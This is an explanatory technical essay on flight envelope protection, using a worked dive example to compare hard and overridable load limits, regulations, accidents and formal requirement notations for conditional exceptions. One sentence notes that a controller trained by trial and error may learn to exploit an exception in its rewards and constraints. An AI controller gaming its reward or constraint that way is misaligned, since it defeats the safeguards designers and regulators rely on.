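# Safety constraints for autonomous flight that must allow context-dependent manoeuvres

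## Load limits, and a dive that cannot be recovered within them

Flight control software protects an aircraft partly by enforcing fixed limits, such as a minimum speed, a maximum bank angle and a maximum load on the wings. Designers choose these limits for ordinary flight, where they work well. Occasionally, though, an aircraft can recover only by exceeding one of them.

An aircraft under automatic control is flying at 200 m/s down a path 30 degrees below the horizontal, wings level, 300 m above flat ground. Its software limits it to 2.5 g, a usual figure for an airliner. At 2.5 g it needs about 349 m of height to level out, so it hits the ground. At 3 g it would need about 264 m and would miss the ground, with its structure loaded beyond what its designers expected in service but below what they built it to survive. A good safety requirement would permit the 3 g pull here but forbid it in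 the same dive at 3,000 m, where the aircraft has enough height to recover at 2.5 g. Such a requirement is hard to write because of where the 2.5 g limit comes from and what happens to the aircraft above it.

### Load factor, stall and the flight envelope

Load factor, written n, is the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and n is 1, or 1 g. The aircraft needs more lift to curve its path upwards. At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight, and everyone aboard feels two and a half times as heavy.

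The load factor n has an aerodynamic limit and a structural one. A wing makes more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle (the angle of attack), until it stalls, when the flow breaks away from the upper surface and lift falls. Lift at a given angle grows with the square of airspeed, so the greatest load factor a wing can produce is (V/Vs)², where V is the airspeed and Vs is the stall speed in level flight. That is 1 g at the stall speed and 4 g at twice the stall speed. The structural limit matters at high speed, where the wing can make more lift than the airframe can carry.

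Engineers draw both bounds on a V-n diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The stall curve climbs from the left until it meets the flat line of the structural limit. A vertical line on the right marks the highest speed. The strength of the structure typically sets this speed, for instance to keep the aircraft clear of flutter (Autenrieb, 2025, *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*). The area inside these lines, together with bounds on altitude and attitude, is the flight envelope, and the control functions that keep the aircraft in it are called envelope protection.

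The stall curve and the structural line cross at the lowest speed at which an aircraft can reach its structural limit. Gray (2016), in *Time Safety Margin*, a US Air Force handbook on planning test dives, calls this the corner speed. A slower aircraft stalls before it can overload itself, but at higher speeds only the pilot or the software can prevent an overload. For a 2.5 g limit, the corner speed is about 1.6 times the stall speed, and the diving aircraft is flying faster than that. If it stalls at 100 m/s, it can produce 4 g at 200 m/s, so it has enough lift to pull harder than the limit allows.

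### What the structure can bear

The software's 2.5 g limit comes from the US structural rules for transport aircraft, part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Limit loads are the greatest loads that designers expect in service, and ultimate loads are limit loads times a factor of safety, which section 25.303 sets at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Section 25.305 requires the structure to carry limit load without "detrimental permanent deformation" and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Section 25.337 sets the limit load factor for manoeuvres, usually 2.5 g upwards for a large airliner, which puts ultimate load at 3.75 g. eCFR's *Title 14* (2026), the continuously updated online edition of the rules, still lists all three sections.

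Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2024), the airframe must meet these strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maneuvering flight load factors* (2024) also requires each aircraft to have operating limits on load factor, which may not exceed the limit load factors from the diagram.

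Up to 2.5 g, the airframe returns to its original shape when the load is removed. Between 2.5 g and 3.75 g, it may bend permanently and may need inspection and repair before it flies again, but it should hold together. Above 3.75 g, the rules don't require it to hold together.

There are reasons to be cautious about letting a controller use the middle region as spare strength. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace the history of the 1.5 factor. The US Air Corps wrote it into its requirements in 1930, at first for tail loads only, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. It was adopted largely because aircraft with about that margin were already flying safely, not because a calculation had produced it. According to the paper, the factor is meant to cover accidental loads above the limit, bending beyond what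 the designers allowed for, and parts made thinner than the stress analysis assumed though still within tolerance. A deliberate hard pull uses the margin meant for accidental loads, and extra bending or thin parts may already have used up some of it. The factor does not cover mistakes in the analysis or in manufacture.

Real aircraft have entered this region and recovered. Zipay and colleagues recount how China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, fell some 30,000 feet out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and subjected the people aboard to as much as 5 g before the captain recovered it. United flight 1722 is a closer match to the dive above. After leaving Maui in December 2022, the Boeing 777 sank from 2,100 feet to about 748 feet (228 m) above the sea. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, records no injuries or damage. It gives no load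 factor because the flight data recorder no longer held data from the flight when the board opened its inquiry. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, put the peak at 2.7 g, citing flight-tracking data and people familiar with the incident. If that is right, the aircraft exceeded 2.5 g without damage, but an unofficial figure so near the limit is weak evidence.

Adam Air flight 574, a Boeing 737 lost in 2007, suffered a structural failure during a dive in which it reached 3.5 g, below the nominal ultimate load factor of 3.75 g. The accident report quoted by FlightGlobal attributes the failure to speed, which reached up to about 490 knots against a design dive speed of 400. An ultimate load factor applies only within an aircraft's speed limits. The aircraft in the dive example also has little speed margin, since 200 m/s is about 390 knots.

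### How much height a pull-up takes

Let γ be the angle of the flight path above the horizontal, so that the dive starts at γ = −30°. Lift acts at right angles to the path and equals n times the weight. The part of the weight that acts against it is cos γ times the weight. What remains bends the path upwards at the rate

dγ/dt = (g/V)(n − cos γ),

which is Gray's equation for the radius of a pull-up in another form. Height meanwhile changes at the rate

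dh/dt = V sin γ.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dh/dγ = (V²/g) · sin γ / (n − cos γ).

If speed and load factor stay constant, the right-hand side is the derivative of (V²/g) ln(n − cos γ). Between a dive angle θ and level flight, then, the aircraft loses a height of

(V²/g) ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)].

In the example, V²/g is about 4,080 m and cos θ is 0.866. Integrating the first equation over the same angles gives the length of the pull.

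| Load factor held | Height lost | Duration | Starting from 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g (limit) | 349 m | 6.9 s | hits the ground |
| 2.76 g | 299 m | 5.9 s | just clears it |
| 3.0 g | 264 m | 5.2 s | clears by 36 m |
| 3.5 g | 213 m | 4.2 s | clears by 87 m |
| 3.75 g (ultimate) | 194 m | 3.8 s | clears by 106 m |

The lowest constant load factor that saves the aircraft is just over 2.75 g, about 10% above the limit. The bottom row shows that a pull at ultimate load would last longer than the three seconds for which the rules require the structure to withstand it.

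Each extra g saves less height than the one before. In the example, the first half g above the limit saves about 85 m and the next half g about 51 m. Gray reports the same pattern for a vertical dive at Mach 0.8, where going from 2 g to 3 g saves as much height, within 5 percent, as going from 3 g to 9 g. The formula gives exactly the same saving in both cases, (V²/g) ln(4/3), so Gray's result supports it. He adds that most pilots find this hard to believe. Even experts have poor intuition about dives. Gray wrote the handbook after a 2009 crash in which an F-22 on a test flight ran out of height while recovering from a supersonic dive, and experienced test pilots were surprised to learn that a 9 g recovery from a vertical dive at Mach 1.6 takes about 13,000 feet. The pattern helps anyone who wants to permit exceedances, because a small one provides most of the height saving.

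The figures in the table are kind to the aircraft, because the formula leaves several things out.

The first is delay. At the start the aircraft is losing 100 m every second, so recovery needs 3.1 g if the controller takes half a second to react, and about 3.7 g, nearly the ultimate load, if it takes a full second.

Load factor also takes time to build. At 3 g per second, the rate Gray uses in many of his examples, the aircraft loses roughly another 35 m while the load builds, and the smallest adequate pull rises from 2.76 g to about 3 g even with no delay. An aircraft that starts in a bank must roll level first and loses still more height.

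Speed is unlikely to stay constant, and the height lost in the recovery grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that began the same dive at 185 m/s would just clear the ground at 2.5 g. But in a 30-degree dive, gravity adds almost 5 m/s every second until drag or reduced thrust offsets it, so the aircraft may not slow down in time.

Finally, there is no safety margin. Gray measures margin as the number of seconds the aircraft could continue on its worst heading before the planned recovery would fail. The aircraft in the example has a margin of 0.9 seconds if it pulls 3.5 g at once. The original Air Force scheme of 2009 allowed margins under 1.5 seconds only in tests with an automatic recovery system, on the ground that a human pilot should not be trusted with them without extraordinary training. Later rules ban such tests altogether.

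### Two requirements that cannot both hold

"Never exceed 2.5 g" and "never hit the ground" are both sensible rules, but no controller can satisfy both from this position. At every angle of the dive, a higher load factor n reduces the height lost per degree of turn, so the best pull-out within the limit holds 2.5 g throughout, and it loses 349 m of height. Banking would not help, because it tilts the lift away from the vertical. An aircraft that keeps to its load limit therefore hits the ground while still descending at 11 degrees, with a downward speed of about 38 m/s.

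One response is to delete the load limit and leave the controller to avoid the ground as best it can. That works for the dive, but it removes the only thing that keeps a fast aircraft from breaking itself during the rest of its life. At twice the aircraft's stall speed, the wing can produce 4 g, which is more than ultimate load, and a faulty sensor or a badly tuned autopilot could cause it to do so. The limit also keeps strength in reserve for uncommanded loads such as gusts. Zipay and colleagues list several airliners that broke up in severe turbulence, including a BOAC Boeing 707 that met a gust load far above its design limit in 1966. If ultimate load is the measure, an aircraft pulling 3 g in cruise has 0.75 g in reserve against such a gust, compared with 1.25 g at the 2.5 g limit.

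Raising the limit is a milder version of the same idea, and it works little better. Suppose the software allows 3 g on an unchanged airframe. The aircraft may now bend parts on an ordinary flight, and the protection still fails when the dive starts at 250 m instead of 300 m. For any fixed limit, there is some height below which a dive cannot be recovered. The manufacturer could strengthen the airframe instead, but this would add weight. Zipay and colleagues cite a relation, fitted to aluminium aircraft of 1930 to 1950, in which cutting the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 percent of structural weight. A rough extrapolation from this suggests that raising the limit load from 2.5 g to 3 g would add about 12 percent. The aircraft would carry that extra weight on every flight to protect against a dive that will hardly ever happen.

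The remaining option is to let the limit depend on the situation, which engineers have done in several ways. Airliner makers have disagreed over whether a limit should be hard, so that the pilot cannot exceed it, or overridable with deliberate force. A written requirement can include an exception and a guard, the condition that must be true before the exception applies. It can also set a budget for how far and how long the aircraft may exceed its normal range. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to fighters, intervenes only when recovery is about to become impossible, and then flies the pull-up. Designers can rank their requirements beforehand, so that when two conflict the less important one gives way. A safety filter between the controller and the control surfaces changes only the commands that would lead to harm. If the controller has learned to fly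 by trial and error, its designers can express the trade-off through rewards and constraints, but it may learn to exploit the exception. All of these methods need the aircraft to recognise, from sensors that may be wrong, that it is in a dive it cannot otherwise survive. Before any of them is used on passenger aircraft, somebody has to test it and satisfy a regulator that the limit still protects the aircraft the rest of the time.

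## Envelope protection in airliners: fixed limits and limits the pilot can override

On an older airliner, cables and hydraulics transmit the pilot's pull on the controls to the tail, and a hard enough pull at high speed can overload the wings. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the movement of the controls and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so software can reduce a command before it takes effect. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into wide use with the A320 in 1988 and used it to keep pilots inside the flight envelope. Boeing later gave its 777 similar software but let a determined pilot override it. In effect, the two companies disagree over whether a pilot in the 30-degree dive should be able to pull 3 g.

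### A hard pull in each aircraft

A control law is the rule by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus calls its rule for a healthy aircraft normal law. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) gives its main limits. Moving the stick forward or back mainly commands a load factor, which the software keeps between −1 g and 2.5 g when the flaps and landing gear are up. Past a certain angle of attack, the stick commands that angle instead, up to a fixed maximum. In a turn, the stick controls the roll rate until the bank reaches 33 degrees, then the bank angle itself, up to 67 degrees. A level turn at 67 degrees needs just over 2.5 g, so the bank limit matches the load limit. The nose can point at most 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down. Near the maximum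 operating speed, the software raises the nose, and the pilot cannot stop it.

These are all hard limits. The 777 has overridable limits on bank, stall and speed. As the pilot nears one, the controls get heavier and warnings appear, but the pilot can exceed the limit by applying enough force.

The Air Line Pilots Association's *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), a report by a pilots' union committee under Captain Ron Rogers, describes Airbus's and Boeing's procedures for avoiding a collision with the ground. Suppose two pilots follow these procedures in the dive example, one with Airbus's limits and the other with Boeing's.

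The Airbus pilot pulls the sidestick fully back and selects takeoff thrust. The speed brakes retract automatically if they are out. At 200 m/s the aircraft reaches its load limit before its angle-of-attack limit, though a slower aircraft would reach the angle-of-attack limit first. The software therefore brings the aircraft to 2.5 g and holds it there. The aircraft hits the ground because the stick is already fully back and the pilot cannot command a higher load.

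The Boeing pilot selects maximum thrust, levels the wings, retracts the speed brakes by hand and pulls the control column back, aiming for a nose-up angle of 20 degrees. A shaking column and a marker on the display warn the pilot when the wing is close to stalling. There is no comparable warning when the load passes 2.5 g. The column just gets heavier, and airliners usually have no instrument that shows load factor. The aircraft misses the ground if the pilot keeps pulling and reaches 3 g, but the wings may break if the pilot pulls much harder than that. The pilot therefore has to find a pull between about 2.8 g and 3.75 g by feel, within a second or so.

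Airbus may have had little choice about its design. Rogers's committee mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that increasing the force needed to move a control works poorly as a warning if the control moves only a short distance, like a sidestick.

### Limits that change with the health of the system

Airbus's hard limits stop applying only when systems fail. According to Airbus, normal law survives any single failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of the protections. The computers then step down in a fixed order, first to alternate law and finally to direct law. Lombaerts and colleagues report that alternate law drops the limits on angle of attack and bank and keeps only the one on load factor. In direct law, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces with no protection. Airbus explains that after a step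 down, the pilot has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind. Since 2020 the company has been upgrading its older fly-by-wire models so that alternate law keeps more of the protections.

Airbus already builds limits that depend on the state of the aircraft's equipment, but they take no account of the ground ahead. A healthy aircraft in the dive stays in normal law and keeps its 2.5 g limit. Even a damaged one would probably keep it, since the load limit is the last to be lost. The pilot also cannot easily choose to switch to a law with fewer protections. The 777 has a guarded switch that shuts off its main flight computers and connects the controls directly to the surfaces, but the Air Line Pilots Association found no approved way to do the same in an Airbus.

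The fixed limits of normal law also ignore ice and damage, either of which can make a wing stall earlier than the software assumes. Lombaerts and colleagues therefore built software that estimates in flight how much lift the wing can still produce, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and recalculates the maximum load factor and bank angle. Airline crews who flew difficult approaches with it in a simulator at Delft found it helped them considerably. The calculation leaves out structural strength, so it can show that a wing can produce enough lift for 3 g but not that the wing would survive the load.

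### What regulators require

Regulators have worried more that load limiters will restrict pilots too much than that they will restrict them too little. The general US rules for airliners have no standard for such limiters, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions, which are extra rules for a novel feature of one design. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for Bombardier's CSeries require the limiter to allow at least 2.5 g and −1 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and at least 2 g and 0 g with them extended. The conditions set no upper bound on the limit and do not require a limit at all. But if a manufacturer sets one above the structural limit load, the controls should have a "very obvious positive tactile feel" to deter the pilot from accidentally exceeding that load.

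An overridable limit above 2.5 g is therefore legal, and so is a hard limit at exactly 2.5 g. The FAA acknowledges that a hard limit removes spare capacity that some pilots have grown used to having for upsets and collision avoidance, since older airliners can exceed their limit load over much of the envelope. The agency nevertheless found no regulatory or safety reason to forbid a limiter. It also used special conditions to cover load limiting, among other features, when it certified the Airbus A380. The Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for the Dassault Falcon 6X, a business jet, repeat that the ordinary rules are inadequate for load limiting.

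Europe's general rules include the same four figures. EASA's *Normal Load Factor Limiting System* (2021), a proposal by the European regulator for one large aircraft, explains that the figures exist so that pilots can change course suddenly to avoid obstacles or terrain. It also mentions that EASA has accepted a limit that falls from 2.5 g at maximum operating speed to 2.25 g at the design dive speed. The aircraft must also have limits on nose-down pitch and speed, and the lower load limit must not hinder recovery from overspeed. In the dive example, an aircraft held to 2.25 g would need 415 m to level out instead of 349 m. A designer who accepts that limit relies on the other protections to keep the aircraft out of such a dive.

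### The case for more than 2.5 g

Rogers's committee at the Air Line Pilots Association argued that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so a limit that nobody can override replaces the pilot's errors with the designer's. Two cases show how a protection can fail in a situation that nobody planned for, though neither involves a load limit. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and aquaplaned with too little weight on its wheels for the software to register a landing. The software locked out reverse thrust, and the aircraft could not stop in time. The designers of the F-16 fighter had not predicted a particular kind of deep stall, and its flight control software left pilots too little authority to recover from it until the aircraft got a manual override.

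The committee also argued that a pilot about to hit the ground should be free to risk structural damage, because hitting the ground is worse. In a simulated Boeing 727 upset, the pilot pulled 3.5 to 4 g and lost more than 5,000 feet before levelling out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. The committee reasoned that the aircraft would have lost much more height with a 2.5 g limit. That is very likely right, although the committee reports no second run with the limit in place.

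The committee's estimate of how much strength is available is less convincing. At 2.5 g, the wings of an A320 at its takeoff weight of 169,750 pounds carry 424,375 pounds, and their ultimate load is 1.5 times that, or about 636,600 pounds. If the aircraft has burned fuel down to 130,000 pounds, that ultimate load corresponds to 4.9 g. The committee itself, citing a senior engineer at Airbus, adds that no engineering analysis supports the figure. One reason to doubt it is that an engine doesn't get lighter as the aircraft burns fuel, so at 4.9 g its mounting has to hold 4.9 times the engine's weight.

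The committee flew ground-escape manoeuvres in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300, starting each from a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The runs with flaps and landing gear up most closely resemble the dive example.

| Aircraft and pull | Pitch rate | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, 250 knots, gradual | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
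| A330, 250 knots, full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| 777, 300 knots, gradual | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, 300 knots, aggressive | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

The committee concluded that the 777's overridable limits gave no distinct advantage in these manoeuvres. Its pilots still preferred them in case of emergencies the designers had not foreseen, a preference the report calls a subjective judgement.

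The tests could hardly have settled the matter, because no run reached 2.5 g and the descents were very shallow, at less than 3 degrees below the horizontal. By the pull-up formula, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses only about 8 feet in a steady 2.25 g pull, and going from 2.5 g to 3.5 g would save less than 3 feet. The 777 lost 60 feet, so it must have lost nearly all of that height while the load was still building. In a shallow descent, then, how quickly the pilot pulls matters far more than how hard. In the dive example, where the aircraft descends 13 times as fast, going from 2.5 g to 3.5 g saves 136 m.

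### The case for a hard limit

The tests do provide evidence for Airbus's main argument, that pilots pull sooner and harder when they know they cannot break the aircraft. The FAA offers the same explanation in its CSeries conditions, but only as a possibility. The standard advice for older airliners is to raise the nose at 3 degrees per second, to avoid overloading or stalling the wings. Before the Air Line Pilots Association published its report, no US airline flying Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had adopted the full back-stick pull that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. In the A330, the full pull cut the height lost from 68 feet to 40, and pilots got more consistent results than in the 777. United Airlines changed its procedure as a result.

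Without a hard limit, a pilot can also pull too much. In one 777 run with the flaps down, the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees. Even at full thrust, the aircraft slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet. It also lost 67 feet at the start, compared with 50 feet in a run with a gentler pull.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered Rogers in an article by Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, but said the design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that call for more than 2.5 g. The dive example partly supports him. Normal law stops the pilot from pointing the nose more than 15 degrees down, which at this speed would limit the descent path to about 17 degrees. From there the aircraft could level out at 2.5 g, losing less than 120 m of height. Something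 other than the pilot could still put it into a 30-degree dive, and Rogers gave violent wake turbulence as an example. He also pointed out that Airbus's software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, which would be unnecessary if the aircraft never left its envelope.

As a compromise, Rogers proposed keeping the limit hard but adding a sidestick button that would raise it from 2.5 g to 3 g, and to 3.5 g on a second press. Lauber objected that an extra half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that there was no data to base training on. The first objection is weak for this dive, because an aircraft that stalls at 100 m/s in level flight can pull 3 g at any speed above about 173 m/s, and the button could leave the angle-of-attack limit in place. Timing is a more serious problem. At 3 g the aircraft clears the ground by 36 m, and it is falling at 100 m/s, so the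 pilot would have to press the button within about a third of a second. With two presses, the pilot would have nearly 0.9 seconds. Both figures assume that the load builds instantly.

Besides the button, Rogers's committee suggested research into a limit that varies with the aircraft's weight, speed and balance. Such a limit would allow the extra load without any action by the pilot, but engineers would first have to establish the aircraft's actual strength in each condition.

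### Two accidents

Rogers's example of a crew that exceeded 2.5 g was China Airlines flight 006, the Boeing 747SP that reached about 5 g over the Pacific in 1985. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when one of four engines lost power. The autopilot held altitude while the speed fell, and it countered the uneven thrust with only the ailerons and spoilers because it could not use the rudder. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell into cloud. He steadied it at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft lost large parts of its tail, as Evans recounts, but landed safely at San Francisco. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

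It is less clear that the 5 g saved them. The captain recalled coming out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and 180 knots, and only then could he see the horizon and regain control. The aircraft's stall speed was about 155 knots, so at 180 knots its wings could produce only about 1.35 g. Producing 5 g would have required about 350 knots, which the aircraft could hardly have reached in the 1,500 feet before it levelled off. The heaviest loads probably came earlier, in the cloud, where the aircraft twice exceeded its maximum operating speed while the captain pulled back, unsure which way it was banked. The first pull may have stopped the speed from rising further, but it also slowed the aircraft to 80 to 100 knots, well below its stall speed. The NTSB's findings, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, attribute the damage to both the loads and the high speeds, so we cannot tell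 whether a 2.5 g limit would have prevented the tail damage or caused the aircraft to crash.

Lauber argued that an Airbus A340 would not have got into this position, because its low-speed protection would have made it descend to keep its speed. That fits the NTSB's account, in which the autopilot held altitude for too long and the captain failed to watch his instruments. However, Lauber was speaking for the manufacturer and offered no simulation of the flight.

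In the other accident, a hard limit kept the pilot from using some of the angle of attack still available. US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, lost thrust in both engines in January 2009 after striking a flock of geese, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone aboard survived. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to soften the impact, a manoeuvre called the flare. The captain had the stick fully back in the last 50 feet, but the nose did not rise as far as he commanded. According to a passage from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), quoted in the pilots' forum discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a simulation by Airbus indicated that the angle-of-attack protection had damped the captain's inputs. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, when the maximum for its weight and configuration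 was 17.5. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The same protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, which would have been disastrous at that height with no engines. The NTSB found that training should teach pilots that the protection may weaken their inputs, a finding reproduced by the FAA (2025). It did not treat the damping as a reason to give pilots an override. Rogers's button would have made no difference, because angle of attack, not load factor, limited the aircraft at about 125 knots. But the case supports his broader point, because the captain could not use the last 3.5 degrees that normal law nominally allowed.

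### What accident rates can show

Airbus claims that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Even if the figure is right, protection may not account for the whole improvement, because newer airliners also have better displays, warnings and autopilots, and their crews have had different training. Airbus does not give the number of accidents or describe how it separated these effects.

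The figure is even less useful for choosing between hard and overridable limits, because Airbus's list of aircraft with envelope protection includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose limits the pilot can override. A fair comparison would count accidents near a limit in Airbus's aircraft and in Boeing's fly-by-wire models of the same age, flown by similar airlines. Such accidents are so rare that even this comparison might be inconclusive. Rogers's report names no airliner that crashed because a hard limit held it to 2.5 g, which suggests that emergencies requiring more than 2.5 g are uncommon. It is weak evidence that the limit is harmless, since few fly-by-wire airliners had been flying for long in 1999.

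### When there is no pilot to override the limit

Boeing's limits work because pilots rarely pull hard on a heavy control column by accident. The software does not need to work out how near the ground is, because a pilot who pulls that hard has already looked and decided. An automatic controller can command 3 g as easily as 2 g, and a fault might cause it to do so. Adding resistance to the controls would not change its commands, so the tactile warning in the FAA's conditions offers no protection against them.

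Pilots also use their judgement to refuse a manoeuvre. In 1999 Airbus was considering having the aircraft that became the A380 pull up automatically in response to ground warnings. Rogers's committee at the Air Line Pilots Association called the idea unconscionable unless the pilot could override it. The committee knew of many false warnings in holding patterns, where aircraft circle one above another and a radar altimeter can register the one below as the ground. A pilot at high altitude knows at once that such a warning is false. An aircraft with nobody aboard can make the same distinction only if its designers have specified beforehand, in terms its sensors can measure, when it may exceed 2.5 g.

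## Writing a limit with conditions and exceptions

US aviation law already has such an exception for pilots. Section 91.3(b), in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, allows a pilot who faces an "in-flight emergency requiring immediate action" to deviate from any rule of part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Part 91 governs how people fly aircraft and requires them to keep to the limits in the flight manual, so the exception would cover a pilot who pulls 3 g to avoid hitting the ground. An Airbus pilot could not pull 3 g even in an emergency, because the software limits the aircraft to 2.5 g.

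The regulator can demand a written report of the deviation afterwards, and a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

Section 91.3 defines neither "emergency" nor "the extent required". The rule works because a trained person interprets both terms on the spot, and other people can later ask whether that judgement was reasonable. Software needs a condition it can evaluate as true or false many times a second, and the prospect of writing a report will not make it more careful.

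### From hazards to constraints

Before writing an exception, designers need to know what each limit protects against and which limits might conflict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works this out for a hypothetical flight test. A neural network trained by trial and error would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot aboard. Separate run-time assurance software would correct any command about to cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace.

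The method starts from unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. The analysts list the hazards that could lead to those losses and turn each hazard into a constraint. They then map which people and components command which others, and examine each command. A command can be dangerous if it comes in the wrong situation, never comes, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. With a load limit, for example, software could lift the limit when the aircraft has plenty of height, fail to lift it in the dive, or restore it before the aircraft has levelled out.

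Hobbs and colleagues arrived at six hard constraints. The aircraft must keep a minimum separation from other aircraft and objects, stay under control, remain in its permitted airspace, and avoid manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the pilot or the structure. It must also store its data and carry out the planned operations, because repeating a test that yielded nothing adds risk. The separation constraint also addresses the hazard of terrain, so the list covers both sides of the conflict in the dive example. The planned test avoids that conflict because the aircraft stays too high to hit the ground. An aircraft in ordinary service has to land, so its designers cannot assume this.

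The analysis also produced four soft constraints, which are desirable but not enforced by the run-time assurance software. When the wingman is within 500 feet of the lead horizontally, it should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. At that range it should also fly at or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown in the past minute, where there may be jet wash. These constraints are soft because the risk depends on how long the aircraft violates them. A quick pass through jet wash may do no harm, but lingering there can wear out the aircraft or lead to a loss of control. The designers would use the soft constraints to train the network, and the safety pilot would decide whether to take over when the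 aircraft violated one.

Three of these constraints are also conditional because they apply only within a certain distance. A condition determines when a requirement applies. What happens when the aircraft breaks the requirement depends on whether it is hard or soft. The dive needs a condition but not a soft limit, since 2.5 g can remain a hard limit in ordinary flight and a higher hard limit can replace it when the condition is true.

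The written altitude constraint requires the wingman to be at or below the lead, but the accompanying formula requires it to be strictly below. A wingman exactly level with the lead therefore violates only the formula. This small slip is harmless here, but it shows how easily a requirement changes meaning between English and mathematics.

### Requirements that a computer can check

NASA built its Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, to prevent such slips. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates it into a logical formula. FRET also explains the requirement in plain language, shows its meaning in a diagram, and lets engineers try out cases in a simulation, as Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*.

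In the FRET requirement "In cruise mode, upon terrain warning, the controller shall within 1 second satisfy load factor ≥ 2", the scope is cruise mode, the condition is the terrain warning, the component is the controller, the timing is within one second, and the response is a load factor of at least 2. FRET requires only the component, the word "shall" and the response. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a recent version that adds an optional probability.

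*Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, by Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, lists the defaults that apply when a sentence leaves out a field. A sentence with no timing means "eventually". "The controller shall satisfy load factor ≤ 2.5" is therefore true of an aircraft that pulls 5 g and later flies level, so the sentence must include "always" to express a limit.

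Conditions are harder to get right. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, had to rewrite one autopilot requirement twice. It set the bank angle the autopilot should hold if the aircraft is banked more than 30 degrees when the pilot engages roll hold mode. In the first version, the requirements tool FRET enforced the response only at the instant the whole condition became true, and in the second, for as long as the condition held. The engineers wanted neither, so their third version used roll hold mode as the scope and applied the response immediately on entering it.

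If a designer wrote a load limit with the same trigger, "Upon sufficient height, the controller shall immediately satisfy load factor ≤ 2.5", the limit would apply only at the instant the aircraft first had enough height. Replacing "immediately" with "always" would keep the limit in force for the rest of the flight, including the dive. To apply the limit only while the aircraft has enough height, the designer has to put the condition inside the response: "The controller shall always satisfy: if height is sufficient, then load factor ≤ 2.5."

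FRET's formulas describe a series of time steps at which each statement is true or false. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes quantities that vary continuously over real time. In it, a ten-second load limit looks like this:

always[0, 10 s] (n ≤ 2.5)

Each formula also has a robustness value, which is positive if the flight satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Engineers calculate it from the inside out:

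| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| n ≤ 2.5 | 2.5 − n |
| not A | the value for A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the lowest value A reaches in the interval |
| eventually A | the highest value A reaches in the interval |

A pull that peaks at 2.3 g satisfies the limit with a robustness of 0.2 g, and one that peaks at 3 g violates it with a robustness of −0.5 g. Unlike a pass or a fail, the robustness value shows how far the load factor could have shifted before the result changed.

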